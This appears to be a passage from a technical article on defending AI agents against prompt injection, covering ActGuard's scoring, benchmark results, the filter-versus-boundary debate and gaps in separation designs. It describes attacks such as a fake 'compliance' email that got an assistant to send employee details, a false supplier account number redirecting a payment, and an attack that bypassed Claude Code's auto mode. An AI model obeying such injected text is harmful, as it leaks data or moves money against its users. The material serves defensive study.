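Here $f$ is the tool the agent chose, and $g$ is the most likely of the tools it had expected to use. $H$ is the user's request and everything that has happened so far, and $H\setminus s$ is $H$ without passage $s$. Dividing by $|f|$ and $|g|$, the number of tokens in each tool's name, stops long names from distorting the comparison.

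Suppose the shop's agent expected to send an email but now proposes a refund, and each tool's name is a single token. With the last line of the ticket visible, the refund tool has a probability of 0.6 and the email tool 0.2. With that line hidden, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.7. The score is $\ln 12-\ln(0.2/0.7)$, or about 3.7, so the line shifted the choice strongly towards the refund. ActGuard passes any text with a score above zero to a second model, the verifier, to decide whether it is an injection. If it is, the software hides only that text and the agent chooses again.

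An injection might instead keep the expected tool and change a value, such as the recipient of an email. When the agent expected the tool, ActGuard searches earlier outputs for the source of the values and sends those passages to the verifier. Without this step, the attack success rate on AgentDyn's everyday errands rose from 3.0% to 24.5%.

The table gives the results for all of AgentDyn. Each cell shows benign utility, utility under attack and attack success rate. DRIFT is an earlier defence that plans the whole job in advance and checks any departure from the plan.

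| Model | No defence | DRIFT | ActGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.7% / 35.4% / 51.1% | 18.3% / 19.1% / 3.6% | 48.3% / 47.5% / 2.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 5.0% / 7.7% / 14.1% | 18.3% / 12.3% / 2.9% | 26.7% / 26.1% / 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0% / 67.7% / 5.4% | 33.9% / 35.5% / 0.9% | 60.0% / 57.5% / 0.0% |

Gemini appears to have become five times as good at ordinary work with ActGuard, an improvement that a defence shouldn't produce. Much of the gain may come from ActGuard's prompt, which also tells the agent to keep using tools until the task is finished. DeepSeek, the most capable of the three at these tasks, gives a better idea of how much the defence impairs ordinary work. Its attack success rate fell by 5 percentage points and its benign utility by 10. The shop might accept that trade-off for an agent that can pay refunds, but probably not for one that only drafts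 replies.

ActGuard does better than advance planning because the agent predicts one step at a time. With DeepSeek, these predictions matched 72% of the agent's actions, while plans for the whole job matched 16%. Under attack, the figures were 70% and 0%.

All these checks take time. Wang and colleagues measured the average time per task, and token use weighted by price:

| Defence | Seconds per task | Weighted tokens (millions) |
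|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 15.5 |
| ProtectAI's detector | 101 | 22.6 |
| ActGuard | 106 | 19.5 |
| PIGuard | 118 | 28.4 |
| CaMeL | 212 | 30.9 |
| DRIFT | 237 | 19.8 |

The caption says these measurements are for DeepSeek, but the success rates printed beside them are for GPT-4o-mini, so the measurements may be from either model. A simple detector can evidently add overhead beyond its own running time, because an agent that loses information it needs may keep trying.

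ActGuard still relies on a model's judgement and offers no guarantee. Wang and colleagues tried two attacks designed with ActGuard in mind, one of which addressed the verifier directly, and neither raised the success rate. Neither attack changed in response to failures, so the tests don't show how ActGuard would fare against an attacker who kept revising the attack.

### Can a filter be a security boundary?

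Many researchers and companies think a filter can't be a security boundary, which is a barrier that designers can rely on even when a determined attacker knows how it works. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while the agents and their defences depend on current language models. Microsoft advises designers to assume that an attacker can make an agent do anything a user could.

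OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that filters struggle because the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks people use on one another. One email reported to the company in 2025 looked like routine correspondence about a reorganisation and told the assistant that it had full authority to send employee details to a "compliance" system. The attack worked in half the tests. To stop such an email, a filter has to detect a lie, often without the context that would expose it. OpenAI says the filters it calls AI firewalls don't usually catch these attacks.

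OpenAI compares an agent to a support worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so it limits how much the worker can refund. Similarly, ChatGPT has a check called Safe Url that looks for information from the conversation in anything the agent is about to send to a third party. If it finds any, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user what would be sent.

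Supporters of filters argue that strict separation makes agents too limited for much of the work people want from them, as the FIDES and CaMeL results suggest. They don't usually claim that filters are perfect. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends using both detection and fixed rules in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. It warns against relying on detection alone, but says that fixed rules alone may not strike the right balance between security and usefulness. According to The Decoder, OpenAI is optimistic that finding attacks and responding quickly can greatly reduce the real-world risk.

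Layered checks can also block more dangerous commands than the human approval they replace. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent and were each asked once to approve a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% refused, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, testers tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded.

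Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he wants more independent evidence and still prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. The evaluation doesn't resolve his doubts, because if its 72 scenarios were a random sample, up to about 4% of all scenarios could still be vulnerable. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that later in August 2026, a new attack that wasn't among those scenarios got past auto mode in 60 to 80% of a small number of runs.

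This is strong evidence against treating auto mode as a boundary, but not against using it. Anthropic recommends it mainly for people who would otherwise turn off approvals altogether, and says it doesn't replace careful human review of critical systems.

How much a team can rely on filters therefore depends on how much damage a miss could do. Suppose the shop's agent meets 1,000 injections a year and its filters stop 99% of them, so ten succeed. If the payment software blocks refunds above £200 and allows only one per ticket, ten hijacked tickets cost at most £2,000. If the agent can instead export the customer database, a single success may cost more than the shop can afford. Better filters would make that success less likely, but the shop can reduce the worst-case loss only by limiting what the agent can access.

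For higher-risk uses, the Frontier Model Forum describes a rule that no agent should have private data, untrusted text and a way to communicate with the outside all at once. An email assistant, for example, could read a stranger's message and the user's inbox but send mail only to approved recipients. This rule is easier to apply than full data tracking, but it rules out an assistant that answers new customers without supervision.

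### What separation leaves uncovered

Separating reading from acting controls what an agent does but not whether its answers are true. A quarantined model that reads the page with the false 24-hour refund deadline can accurately extract "24 hours". The planning model never receives the page, no unexpected tool runs and no private data leaves the shop, but the customer still gets the wrong answer. Costa and colleagues note that an email could likewise make the quarantined model return an empty summary.

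A stricter policy could accept only trusted values. It would block the false deadline if the page were labeled "untrusted", but it would also stop the agent from passing on anything it learned from the web or from customers.

The same difficulty arises when the false value leads to an action the user did request. If the user asks to pay a supplier and the supplier's email contains a false new account number, the plan already includes a payment. CaMeL could hold the payment because the account number came from an email, but somebody would then have to check every legitimate change of account. ActGuard might not stop the payment, because its verifier is instructed to treat payment details on a bill as part of the task when the user has asked to pay that bill.

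An attacker can also influence the small choices that a separated system allows. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that asks a separate model whether each file is an invoice and sends the invoices to the accounts department. Instructions in a malicious file can't make the agent send other documents, but they can make the model accept that file as an invoice. They add that a fixed plan doesn't protect against an injection in the user's own message, which can happen when the user pastes text from a website without reading it closely.

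Labels protect less well when people or software assign them incorrectly. Microsoft's Agent Framework treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. GitHub labels everything in a private code repository as trusted, so if an employee copies a stranger's bug report into one, any instructions in the report become trusted too.
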